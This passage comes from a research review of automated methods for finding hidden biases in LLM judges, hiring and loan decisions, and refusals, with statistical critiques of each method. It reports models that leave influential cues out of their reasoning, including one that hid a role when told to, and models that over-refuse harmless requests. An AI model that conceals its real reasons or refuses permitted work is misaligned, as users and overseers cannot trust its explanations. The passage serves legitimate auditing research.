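2. The judge compares the answers and gives its reasons, and the search collects the pairs it gets wrong.
3. The judge explains each of these mistaken choices again in more detail.
4. The teacher reads the answers and the explanations and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
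5. The teacher merges duplicates and drops biases that are already in the library.
6. The teacher writes each remaining candidate into the wrong answers of a second dataset, JudgeBench. A candidate joins the library if the judge now makes more mistakes than on the original pairs.

The search stops when a round adds nothing new, or after four rounds. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rounds added 9, 4, 1 and 0 biases.

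*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) suits the last step because it is designed to test whether judges recognise correct answers, whereas most earlier benchmarks tested agreement with human preferences. Its 620 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

The extra explanation in step 3 is meant to draw out more of the judge's faulty reasoning. It slightly increased the number of biases found, from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

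### More biases, smaller effects

The search validated between 14 and 48 biases per judge. The last column of the table gives each judge's error rate, averaged over all its validated biases.

| Judge | Validated biases | Error on original pairs | Average error with a bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
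| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The judges' error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 11.1 points, in mathematics. Lai and colleagues suggest that bias does more damage on easier tasks, and the judges had made the fewest mistakes in mathematics. They therefore also had the most correct verdicts there that bias could turn into errors.

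In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had fewer biases, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that stronger judges are less affected. But the average effect of each bias was larger in the largest model (10.1 points) than in the smallest (4.5 points).

The number of biases found also depends on the search. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, so the teacher has fewer to read. In a single-round test on another benchmark, using all the data instead of a quarter of it raised the count for Mistral-7B from 12 to 27. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases as the teacher, gpt-oss-120B found 19 and gpt-oss-20B found 9.

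### Names that explain little

Lai and colleagues give two representative examples of the discovered biases. "Novelty bias" is a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. "Exact match bias" is a preference for answers that exactly match the source text or a reference, even when other answers are just as good.

Descriptions such as unusual information or an exact match aren't much use to a developer. Whether information is unusual depends on the reader, so two people could easily disagree about which answers contain it. An exact match is easier to check, but the judge sees only a question and two answers, so there is often no source or reference to match. "Triple spaces between words" is a much better description because anyone can add triple spaces to a new answer and repeat the test.

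Some of the other names describe a mistake instead of an attribute. "Numerical bias" is a tendency to make calculation errors, and "algorithm misidentification bias" comes from one case where the judge mistook one method of finding prime numbers for another. Many names also overlap. Qwen3-8B's list includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", along with biases towards elaboration, explanation and information.

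The instructions to the teacher probably contribute to this because they explicitly call for a cognitive bias, which invites terms from psychology textbooks, such as "hindsight bias" and "moral licensing" (feeling free to do wrong after doing good). Wang and colleagues avoided mentioning bias to their proposing model for a similar reason.

The instructions also include length bias as an example, with a definition. When Lai and colleagues started the search from five social biases instead, such as gender and racial stereotypes, it reported length bias as a discovery in all three judges they tried, with the example's definition copied word for word. If the instructions hadn't included the example, this would have been good evidence that the search can recover a known bias. Length bias is also among the 14 validated biases for Qwen3-8B, although it was in the library from the start.

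The same experiment found almost no new social biases, but this doesn't justify Lai and colleagues' suggestion that judges are largely unaffected by them. The search can propose only biases that the teacher detects in the judge's mistakes, and a judge could favour one group without its output ever mentioning the preference.

### Any increase counts

The rule for accepting a candidate is simply

error rate with the bias added > error rate on the original pairs

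It includes no significance test. If rewriting the answers changed some verdicts only at random, the error rate would still rise about half the time, so about half of the candidates with no real effect would pass. Arcuschin and colleagues, by contrast, use McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction at this stage.

In the detailed results for Qwen3-8B, moral licensing passed the rule because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. But the error rate on the original pairs also varied between rounds, from 36.6% to 37.1%, and the same result would have failed in the third round.

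Most of the 14 biases look more solid than that. Elaboration bias, for example, raised the error rate to 46.8%, a net change of about 63 verdicts. If a fifth of the verdicts changed, a rise of more than about 3.5 percentage points would be significant under McNemar's test, before correcting for the number of candidates. Twelve of the 14 biases raised the error rate by more than that.

The rule is least reliable for judges that barely beat guessing, which has an error rate of 50%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with the most validated biases, was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs. Its average error on code fell slightly when the biases were present, which Lai and colleagues attribute to randomness in a judge that can't do the task. The same randomness can also raise the error, and the rule would accept those increases as biases.

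The average rise of 6.9 points is probably somewhat too high as well, because the reported effects are measured on the same 620 pairs used to determine which biases pass.

### Length, changed answers and polish

Even a significant rise could come from something else that the teacher changed, and Lai and colleagues checked two possibilities.

One explanation for a rise is that the teacher sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which the judge would be correct to choose. When gpt-oss-120B compared the final answers in each pair, the two matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the pairs from three rewritten datasets. Changed answers can therefore explain about 2 points of a rise, well below the average effect but more than the whole effect of moral licensing.

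The other possibility is length. In a test on RewardBench, the rewritten answers were almost a third longer than the originals, so Lai and colleagues shortened them to roughly the original length and ran the judges again.

| Version of the worse answer | Llama-3.1-8B's error | Mistral-7B's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to the original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
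| Rewritten to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same, cut to the original length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

They conclude that length is not the main cause, because the error rate stays above the original after cutting. But cutting shrinks the rises from 21.5 and 20.0 points to 3.0 and 1.4, so length could explain most of the effect.

Cutting is a crude control, though, because it removes the end of an answer, which often contains the conclusion, and may remove the sentences that express the bias. Either removal would make the answer less attractive for reasons other than length, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect comes from length. A better test would have the teacher write versions with and without the bias at the same length.

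A more serious confound is that the teacher, a 72-billion-parameter model, also polishes the wrong answer. It is told both to reflect the bias and to ensure "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness", while the right answer is left unchanged. This polish could mislead a judge whatever bias the instructions name. It would also explain why the biases listed for Qwen2.5-1.5B include preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations.

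Lai and colleagues argue that the effects don't come from the teacher. If they did, a weaker teacher should introduce more spurious biases, but gpt-oss-20B found fewer than gpt-oss-120B. However, a stronger teacher probably also writes more persuasively, so it would also appear to find more biases if the judge were responding to the polish of the rewritten answers. A placebo edit could distinguish the effect of polish from the effect of the bias. The teacher would rewrite each wrong answer under the same instructions but with no bias to add, and a candidate bias would pass only if it raised the error rate more than the placebo did.

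### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark. They wrote each of ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B into the wrong answer of all 620 JudgeBench pairs, which gave 6,200 new pairs. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
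|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise is 25.9 points, and Lai and colleagues conclude that biases found with little compute in a small model also affect much larger ones. The comparison can't show this, because the two sets contain different mixtures of questions. Filtering on Qwen3-32B's mistakes favours questions that are hard even without a bias, and each question can appear up to ten times. If Qwen3-32B would have failed on 124 of the original pairs (20%) however the wrong answer was worded, those pairs alone, at ten appearances each, would supply 1,240 of the 1,341 pairs.

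The missing comparison would be easy to make. The five judges could grade the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs, and the difference in results would show how much difficulty the rewriting adds. Until someone does this, JudgeBench-Pro's results show that the test is hard for judges, but they can't be used to measure bias.

### Training on the discovered biases

Researchers can also use the biases the search finds to try to correct the judges. Lai and colleagues had the teacher write these biases into the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then trained two of the judges on this data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

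| Training | Mistral-7B, overall | Mistral-7B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, overall | Llama-3.1-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 13.6% | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| Original data | 20.6% | 22.9% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| Data with biases added | 13.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 15.4% |

Compared with no training, training on the new data lowered the two judges' overall error by only 1.0 and 1.2 points, and it raised their error on safety questions by 6.6 and 1.9 points. The new data looks much better when compared with the original data because the original data made both judges worse. A developer who uses the judge to compare the safety of answers would be better off without this training.

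These are also error rates on ordinary pairs, so they don't show whether the biases weakened. That would require testing the trained judges on rewritten pairs like those in the search. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) explores an alternative to training, in which frontier models examine their own verdicts for bias.

### Stronger judges

The judges in these experiments are much weaker than current ones. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports that, with reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 judges 94.7% of a 350-pair subset of JudgeBench correctly and GPT-5.6 judges 93.1% correctly. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes BiasScope but doesn't test it on such models. Running the search on these stronger judges would be informative, partly because when a judge rarely errs on the original pairs, its errors on the altered pairs are less likely to be due to chance.

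Subramanian's tests of known cues suggest that the search would still find biases. Fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of all four commercial judges tested, including Opus 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most verdicts, and the effect remained in rewrites that had passed two other language-model checks for unchanged substance. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since an angry answer can be less helpful than a calm one.

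BiasScope would have trouble finding an aversion to anger, because it adds attributes only to wrong answers and keeps those that raise the error rate. Making a wrong answer angry would lower the error rate. BiasScope would also reject the note in another of Subramanian's tests, which claimed that the wrong answer had been verified. The note raised Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the judge treated it as a bad sign. Adding each attribute to right answers as well would reveal such effects.

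Results on JudgeBench may also not carry over to other uses, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges' rankings differed considerably across three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all of them.

Many tasks have no single right answer to serve as the standard. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, instead use developers' choices between two pieces of code. Their system, TRACE, has a language model list how the two differ and combines the list with criteria from human reviewers. It then estimates how much weight developers and each of 13 judges give every criterion. A judge counts as misaligned on a criterion only if the 95% confidence interval for its weight excludes the developers' weight, a stricter rule than BiasScope's.

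TRACE found eight criteria on which judges and developers differed significantly. In chats about code, for example, judges preferred longer explanations and developers shorter ones. These are correlations in existing answers, so they don't show that length itself sways the judges.

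## How can a search find cues that a model never mentions?

BiasScope gets its candidate biases partly from a judge's explanations of its own mistakes, so it will probably miss any bias that those explanations leave out. Arcuschin and colleagues built their search to find such biases. They call a bias unverbalized if it changes a model's decisions but the model doesn't cite it as a reason in its written reasoning.

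### Why reading the reasoning isn't enough

A common way to test a model's reasoning is to ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it, the reasoning is incomplete. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

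These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. When pattern matching and LLM judges identified acknowledgments, hints that gave someone's opinion were among those that models acknowledged least often (53.9%). Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords in a very similar set of cases, and models seemed to acknowledge opinions more often than any other hint. A model that writes "the professor suggests B" has mentioned the hint without saying that the hint changed its answer.

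The keyword search also found that in 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, its reasoning contained words related to the hint but its final answer didn't. A reader who saw only the answer would miss them. In another 11.8% of the cases, neither contained such words.

A simple instruction can also keep a cue out of a model's reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, agree or disagree with political statements in the role of a radical Republican. The role raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and the model cited the role 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, agreement rose by 39 points and the model never cited the role.

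Hints and roles like these are conspicuous. A model may be even less likely to mention an ordinary detail about a person. For example, Claude hardly ever mentioned the recognised users in its reasoning.

### From 30 applications to a list of suspects

Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, an unverbalized bias has to meet two conditions:

- The attribute changes decisions. The discordant pairs split too unevenly to be chance (by McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction).
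- The model rarely cites the attribute. Its reasoning gives the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the discordant pairs.

The second condition ignores pairs in which both versions received the same decision, because they give no evidence that the attribute influenced it. GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute. A paraphrase counts as a citation, and so does a remark that the attribute is not a factor, but repeating a detail from the application doesn't. On 100 test examples, GPT-5 mini agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Most disagreements were cases where GPT-5 mini found a citation and the annotators didn't, so its errors are more likely to make the search miss a bias than report a false one.

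The search then works as follows:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups of similar texts, using text embeddings, and take three from each group.
2. Have OpenAI's o3 read these 30 inputs and propose attributes that might sway a biased person. For each attribute, o3 also writes instructions for adding and removing it, and a note on what to look for in the reasoning.
3. Have a rewriter produce versions of the inputs with and without each attribute, and discard attributes whose versions differ in other important ways.
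4. Have the target model decide on a sample of the original inputs, and drop any attribute that it cites in more than 30% of these decisions.
5. Test the remaining attributes on counterfactual pairs in stages, and drop any that the model cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.

For example, o3 proposed 256 attributes for the loan applications, and 152 remained after the search removed duplicates and poor edits. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the target model, the search dropped 68 of these because Claude cited them in its ordinary decisions, and 59 because Claude cited them when its decision changed. Another 22 had no significant effect, which left three.

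Unlike the proposing model in Wang and colleagues' search, o3 is given no scores or decisions, so it proposes attributes without evidence of which ones matter. It can propose gender or religion this way, but it probably wouldn't propose something like triple spaces, and this search has no later rounds that could mutate another proposal into that one.

### Stopping a test early

Testing every attribute on every input would take a lot of computation. So the search starts with about 200 inputs and doubles the number at each stage until it has used them all, which takes four to six stages. After each stage, it can stop testing an attribute if the effect is already clear or the test has almost no chance of succeeding.

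Because the search checks the results repeatedly, its early thresholds have to be stricter. It uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which comes from clinical trials:

threshold at this stage = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

Here *t* is the share of the inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is how many standard errors an effect must exceed to pass the final stage. In Claude's loan test, 84 attributes got past the first check for citations. The final threshold is therefore 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006, which makes *z* about 3.43. After 1,490 of the 2,500 inputs, *t* is about 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.000009. After the first 200 inputs, the threshold is so strict that almost nothing could pass.

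Once an attribute has at least 25 discordant pairs, the search simulates the rest of the test, assuming the effect measured so far is real, and drops the attribute if fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance. In the hiring task, for instance, one model accepted 27.5% of candidates when they listed their pronouns and 29.1% when they didn't, with a p-value of 0.059. A researcher testing only that attribute might have collected more data, but the p-value was much too far above the corrected threshold for the search to continue.

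Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for seven models and three tasks. Stopping early doesn't add false alarms, because the Bonferroni correction still counts the dropped attributes, but it can miss small real effects.

### Effects on hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Gemma 3 models. The models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and which students to admit. Each row of the table combines closely related attributes.

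| Task | What raised the chance of a yes | Models affected | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being female | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | A name or affiliation associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being female | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
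| Loans | Flawless English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Being female | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The search reported 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Many of them are different tests of the same thing, so grouping them as in the table gives 31 combinations of model, task and attribute.

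About a third of the 52 results have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, even though they passed a very strict test. This is because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals as if the two versions described separate groups of applicants, which makes the intervals wider than they would be if they accounted for the pairing. For religion in Claude's loan decisions, they give an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the p-value from the paired test implies one of about 2.2 to 5.2.

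Other researchers had already found the gender and race effects by hand in the same résumés. It is encouraging that the search found them again, but o3 was likely to propose gender and race because its instructions gave protected attributes as an example of what to look for. Every gender effect favoured women and every ethnic effect favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overshot, though they have no direct evidence for this. They tested only one job, software engineer, so the results can't show whether women would have the same advantage when applying for a nursing job.

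The effects of fluent Spanish, flawless English and formal tone are new findings, but less consistent. To see whether models value Spanish in particular or any second language, the researchers added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points for one model and by 0 to 2.5 for the others. The researchers think the models may be responding partly to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests. Spanish may also be more useful than German to an American employer. None of these results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only one with the original bias.

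A model can use the same attribute in two tasks but mention it in only one, so checking its reasoning on one task is a poor guide to what it will leave out on another. When the quality of the English changed Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the model cited it only 1% of the time. In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses, so the search didn't count it as an unmentioned cue.

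The search will report mostly small effects, because models tend to mention the cues that have large ones. In one test, living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points, but the model cited the location every time a decision changed.

### When a low citation rate can mislead

Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the loan decisions that changed when the religion changed, well below the 30% limit. But some decisions change by chance, and an accurate explanation of those would not cite religion.

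The effect of 3.7 points and its p-value imply about 355 discordant pairs among the 2,500 applications, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against. If all 131 were due to chance, about as many of the 224 would be too, and religion would have caused only about 93 changes. A model that cited religion in all 93 would have a citation rate of 26% and would still count as silent. Claude's rate of 12.4% corresponds to about 44 pairs, so it could have disclosed nearly half of the changes that religion caused.

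The result for ethnicity is much stronger. Claude approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and by the same calculation, ethnicity accounts for about 89 of the 150 changed decisions. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the 150. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude found the income suspicious for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it strong when the application described him as African American.

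Running each version several times would help separate real effects from chance. The search could then check whether the model cites the attribute, but only where the attribute reliably changes the decision.

### A model that talks about demographics

The search flagged 30 attributes as unverbalized biases in at least one of the other six models, but only three of them in Grok 4.1 Fast. Of the remaining 27, the search excluded 10 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no significant effect.

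Grok comments on applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models. In ordinary admissions decisions, it cited one attribute related to race 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It inferred from one applicant's first name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this added "diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

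A mention of a cue counts as a citation whether the response describes the cue as an influence or denies that it had any. A model could therefore mention race in every loan decision, call it irrelevant and still approve one group more often, and the search would not detect the bias.

Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist in Grok's admissions decisions. This is plausible, because the search found two race effects in Grok's hiring decisions, but it isn't established. If a model often cites an attribute in ordinary decisions, the search drops that attribute before measuring its effect, so nobody knows how much race changed Grok's admissions decisions. A better search would measure every attribute's effect and report the citation rate next to it, although this would take more model queries.

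### Unmentioned reasons that are good ones

A model may also leave out a good reason. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on Gemma 2 9B, it flagged only one attribute, asking for a smaller loan relative to income, which raised approvals by 3.7 points. The p-value was 0.001, which would not be significant after correcting for all 281 attributes in that run, so the effect may be due to chance. If the effect is real, the only fault would be an incomplete explanation, because a lender ought to consider this ratio.

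The search can't distinguish this case from the one where Claude treated the janitor's income differently, so Arcuschin and colleagues call its findings only candidates for an audit.

### Training models to report what they relied on

Developers could also train models to disclose what influenced them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Did the Model Use That?* for information that comes with a question, such as an answer the user suggested or a web search result.

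Zhou and colleagues first test whether the information mattered by removing it. The model answers once with the information and four times without it. Suppose a user suggests "Paris" and the model answers "Paris". If the model gives that answer at most once in the four runs without the suggestion, the suggestion counts as influential. If it gives that answer at least three times, the suggestion counts as having no influence. Cases where it gives that answer twice are left out. A suggestion that the model rejects also counts as having no influence.

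The model must end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and names the information that the answer depends on, or says "none". The score for these lines is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases reported + share of non-influential cases not reported)

A model that always or never names the user's suggestion scores 0.5. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on questions with user suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported only 10% of the suggestions that changed its answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol reported 17%. GPT-5 mini reported 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion made no difference.

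The training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line to match the label. If a suggestion was influential, the rewritten line includes the suggestion and a statement that the model would not have given this answer without it. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The table gives balanced accuracy for user suggestions on new questions.

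| Model | Before training | After training | After training, only where the answer matches the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The last column is the fairest measure. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. But users can already see whether the answer matches, so the rule gives them no new information, and it scores exactly 0.5 when the answer matches the suggestion.

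The trained models may have learned which questions are hard for them rather than how to observe their own workings. A simple classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well, though less well than one also given the model's report. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect.

The trained Qwen3-8B still made errors in 16% of scored responses across six types of information. In one response, it agreed with a user's suggestion that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas* and wrote that it had relied on nothing. Without the suggestion, it had answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. It also often credited a user for an answer it would have given anyway.

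### Reports in the reasoning and in the answer

Other methods train the reasoning or explanation instead of a separate line in the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), a second model reads the target model's reasoning about a question that contains a cue and predicts what the target would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning to disclose the cue's influence, and the training favours the rewritten version. This added 35 points to gpt-oss-120B's score on a measure that combines detected influences and false alarms. The improvement did not extend to cues that point away from an answer.

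In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word into a question and reward the model for mentioning it if, and only if, it changed the decision. The correlation between a word's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Cheah and colleagues labelled which words were influential before training and did not update the labels, so part of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions. They also report results for cues about other people's opinions, but those scores are identical for two different training methods, which suggests a mistake in at least one set.

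Training a model to mention cues in its reasoning may not help users who see only the answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

All these methods have trouble with kinds of cue that their training didn't cover. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on inserted words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen3-8B showed no comparable transfer. CREDIT did better after training on four types of information. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, a type the training hadn't included, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score for reporting its reliance on search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

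An auditor who can rerun a model has little need for the model's own reports of what influenced it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single run without the suggestion identifies influence with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is somewhat optimistic because that run is one of the four used to assign the label. Each cue that CREDIT covers also points to a particular answer, which makes the source easy to name. An applicant's religion or formal tone doesn't point to an answer, and nobody has shown that a model trained with CREDIT would report its influence. For cues like these, changing the input and comparing the decisions remains more reliable.

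## How would such a search be built for refusals and sycophancy?

Nobody appears to have published a full search for the irrelevant cues behind refusals or sycophancy, but several groups have built parts of one. An auditor could combine these parts with the methods that already find biases in reward models, judges and hiring decisions.

### Refused topics and feared words

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for topics that a model won't discuss. Its crawler gets a model to list sensitive topics and uses each one as the starting point for another list. To check a topic, the crawler has the model write six requests about it and then respond to them. The topic counts as refused if the model refuses at least half the time.

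They first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them according to the detailed results (31 according to the abstract), while asking the model for a list found 28. The crawler was more useful on a DeepSeek model, where it found politically sensitive Chinese topics that simple prompting missed.

A map of topics doesn't show whether a user's name or tone would change the response to a request, and Rager and colleagues can't tell whether a developer intended a particular refusal. Two of their findings still matter for any search. Their short template questions missed refusals that depend on the style of a request, such as refusals of incomplete requests, but realistic requests revealed them. They also found that an auditor has to test the version of a model that people actually use. When they tested a DeepSeek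 model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship, a version compressed to run more cheaply refused ten groups of topics, and the uncompressed version refused none.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, come closest to a search for cues. They score 71,583 words by how strongly each one pushes a model towards refusing:

1. Add either a harmful word or a neutral one, such as "bomb" or "garden", to the end of a prompt, and record the model's activations just before it starts to answer. Repeat this for 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words.
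2. Average the differences between the harmful and neutral versions to get a direction that stands for the push towards refusal.
3. Add every word in the vocabulary to 48 benign prompts that the model tends to refuse, and measure how far each word moves the activations along that direction.

The scan takes fairly little compute because the model never has to write an answer. To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues added 40 words to new prompts and counted refusals. The correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusals was 0.92 for Qwen3.5-4B, the model they used to develop the method, and 0.54 to 0.96 for seven others. They also replaced the highest-scoring word in benign prompts with a synonym. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, this cut refusals by 5 to 29 percentage points, while replacing a word with a score near zero cut them by 1 to 5.

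The scan also did better than intuition, finding influential words of a kind that Zhang and colleagues hadn't thought to try. They had picked 24 words, in six groups, that they expected to reassure a model, including words that suggest an educational or professional purpose. None of the groups lowered refusals significantly, and one raised them.

But a word's score depends on the prompts in the scan. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words on prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, but higher than only 70% on prompts that it almost always answers. The two rankings of words had a correlation of just 0.32.

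An added word may also be relevant to the request. Ten high-scoring words raised refusals of ordinary prompts by 37 points, but in 98.6% of these refusals the model treated the word as part of the request. A user who ends a request with a slur may be asking for something different. The synonym test is more convincing because it keeps the meaning. Neither test covers cues larger than a word or short phrase, such as a formal tone. The scan also works only on models whose activations the auditor can read.

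### Rules, masks and directions

A search for other kinds of cue needs a reliable way to tell whether a text contains one. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes each cue as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps a cue if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the cue, the code checks that it is gone, and another model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the edits make the classifier being tested less likely to choose the associated label, the system counts the cue as one the classifier relies on.

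In a test on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the search found ten cues in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One cue, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. An auditor who only compared refused and answered requests could likewise mistake a cue that correlates with refusals for one that causes them.

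The system also tested 13 cues in film reviews, mostly sentiment words, and found that the classifier relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, since such words are legitimate evidence. But the edits preserved each review's sentiment, so the result may only mean that the classifier could make the same predictions without those words.

Code works well for finding surface cues in requests, such as triple spaces or a missing question mark, because the checks take very little compute and always give the same result for the same text. It can't detect tone or an implied purpose, a limit Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their editor often removes several cues at once, which makes the effect of each one look larger than it is.

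Another approach is to take a single prompt and find which part of it caused the behaviour. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) replace words or sentences with underscores, generate several outputs and score them with a classifier. The explanation is a smallest set of words that, when masked, brings the score below a threshold. For example, masking "horrible" in the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" raised the average sentiment of GPT-2's stories from negative to positive.

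The method was tested on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. With a classifier that detects refusals, it could identify the words that led to a particular refusal. But masking a word may also remove what makes a request harmful, and an impatient tone doesn't depend on any single word, so the method could miss it.

The method can also flag words by chance when they have no effect. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to a right-leaning article 60% of the time, and masking any one word makes no difference. With ten articles per test, as in the study of political leaning, each word has a 17% chance of seeming to bring the rate below half, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the ten will. The method is therefore better for suggesting cues than for confirming them.

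In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for the causes of refusal inside the model. They train a small extra layer to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether the model's chance of refusing is high, medium or low. The training assumes that changing one underlying concept can move a request from one level to another. They fixed the number of directions at two in advance, and interpreted the resulting directions as harmfulness and topic by looking at where harmful, harmless and harmless-but-alarming requests fell. This is too coarse to identify a cue, although a separate direction for topic is consistent with models refusing harmless requests because of their subject.

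### A design for refusals

The following design is a synthesis of published methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Define grades of help, from a full answer to a refusal.
2. Collect requests that the target model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.
3. Propose cues, both from the requests alone and from differences between refused and answered versions.
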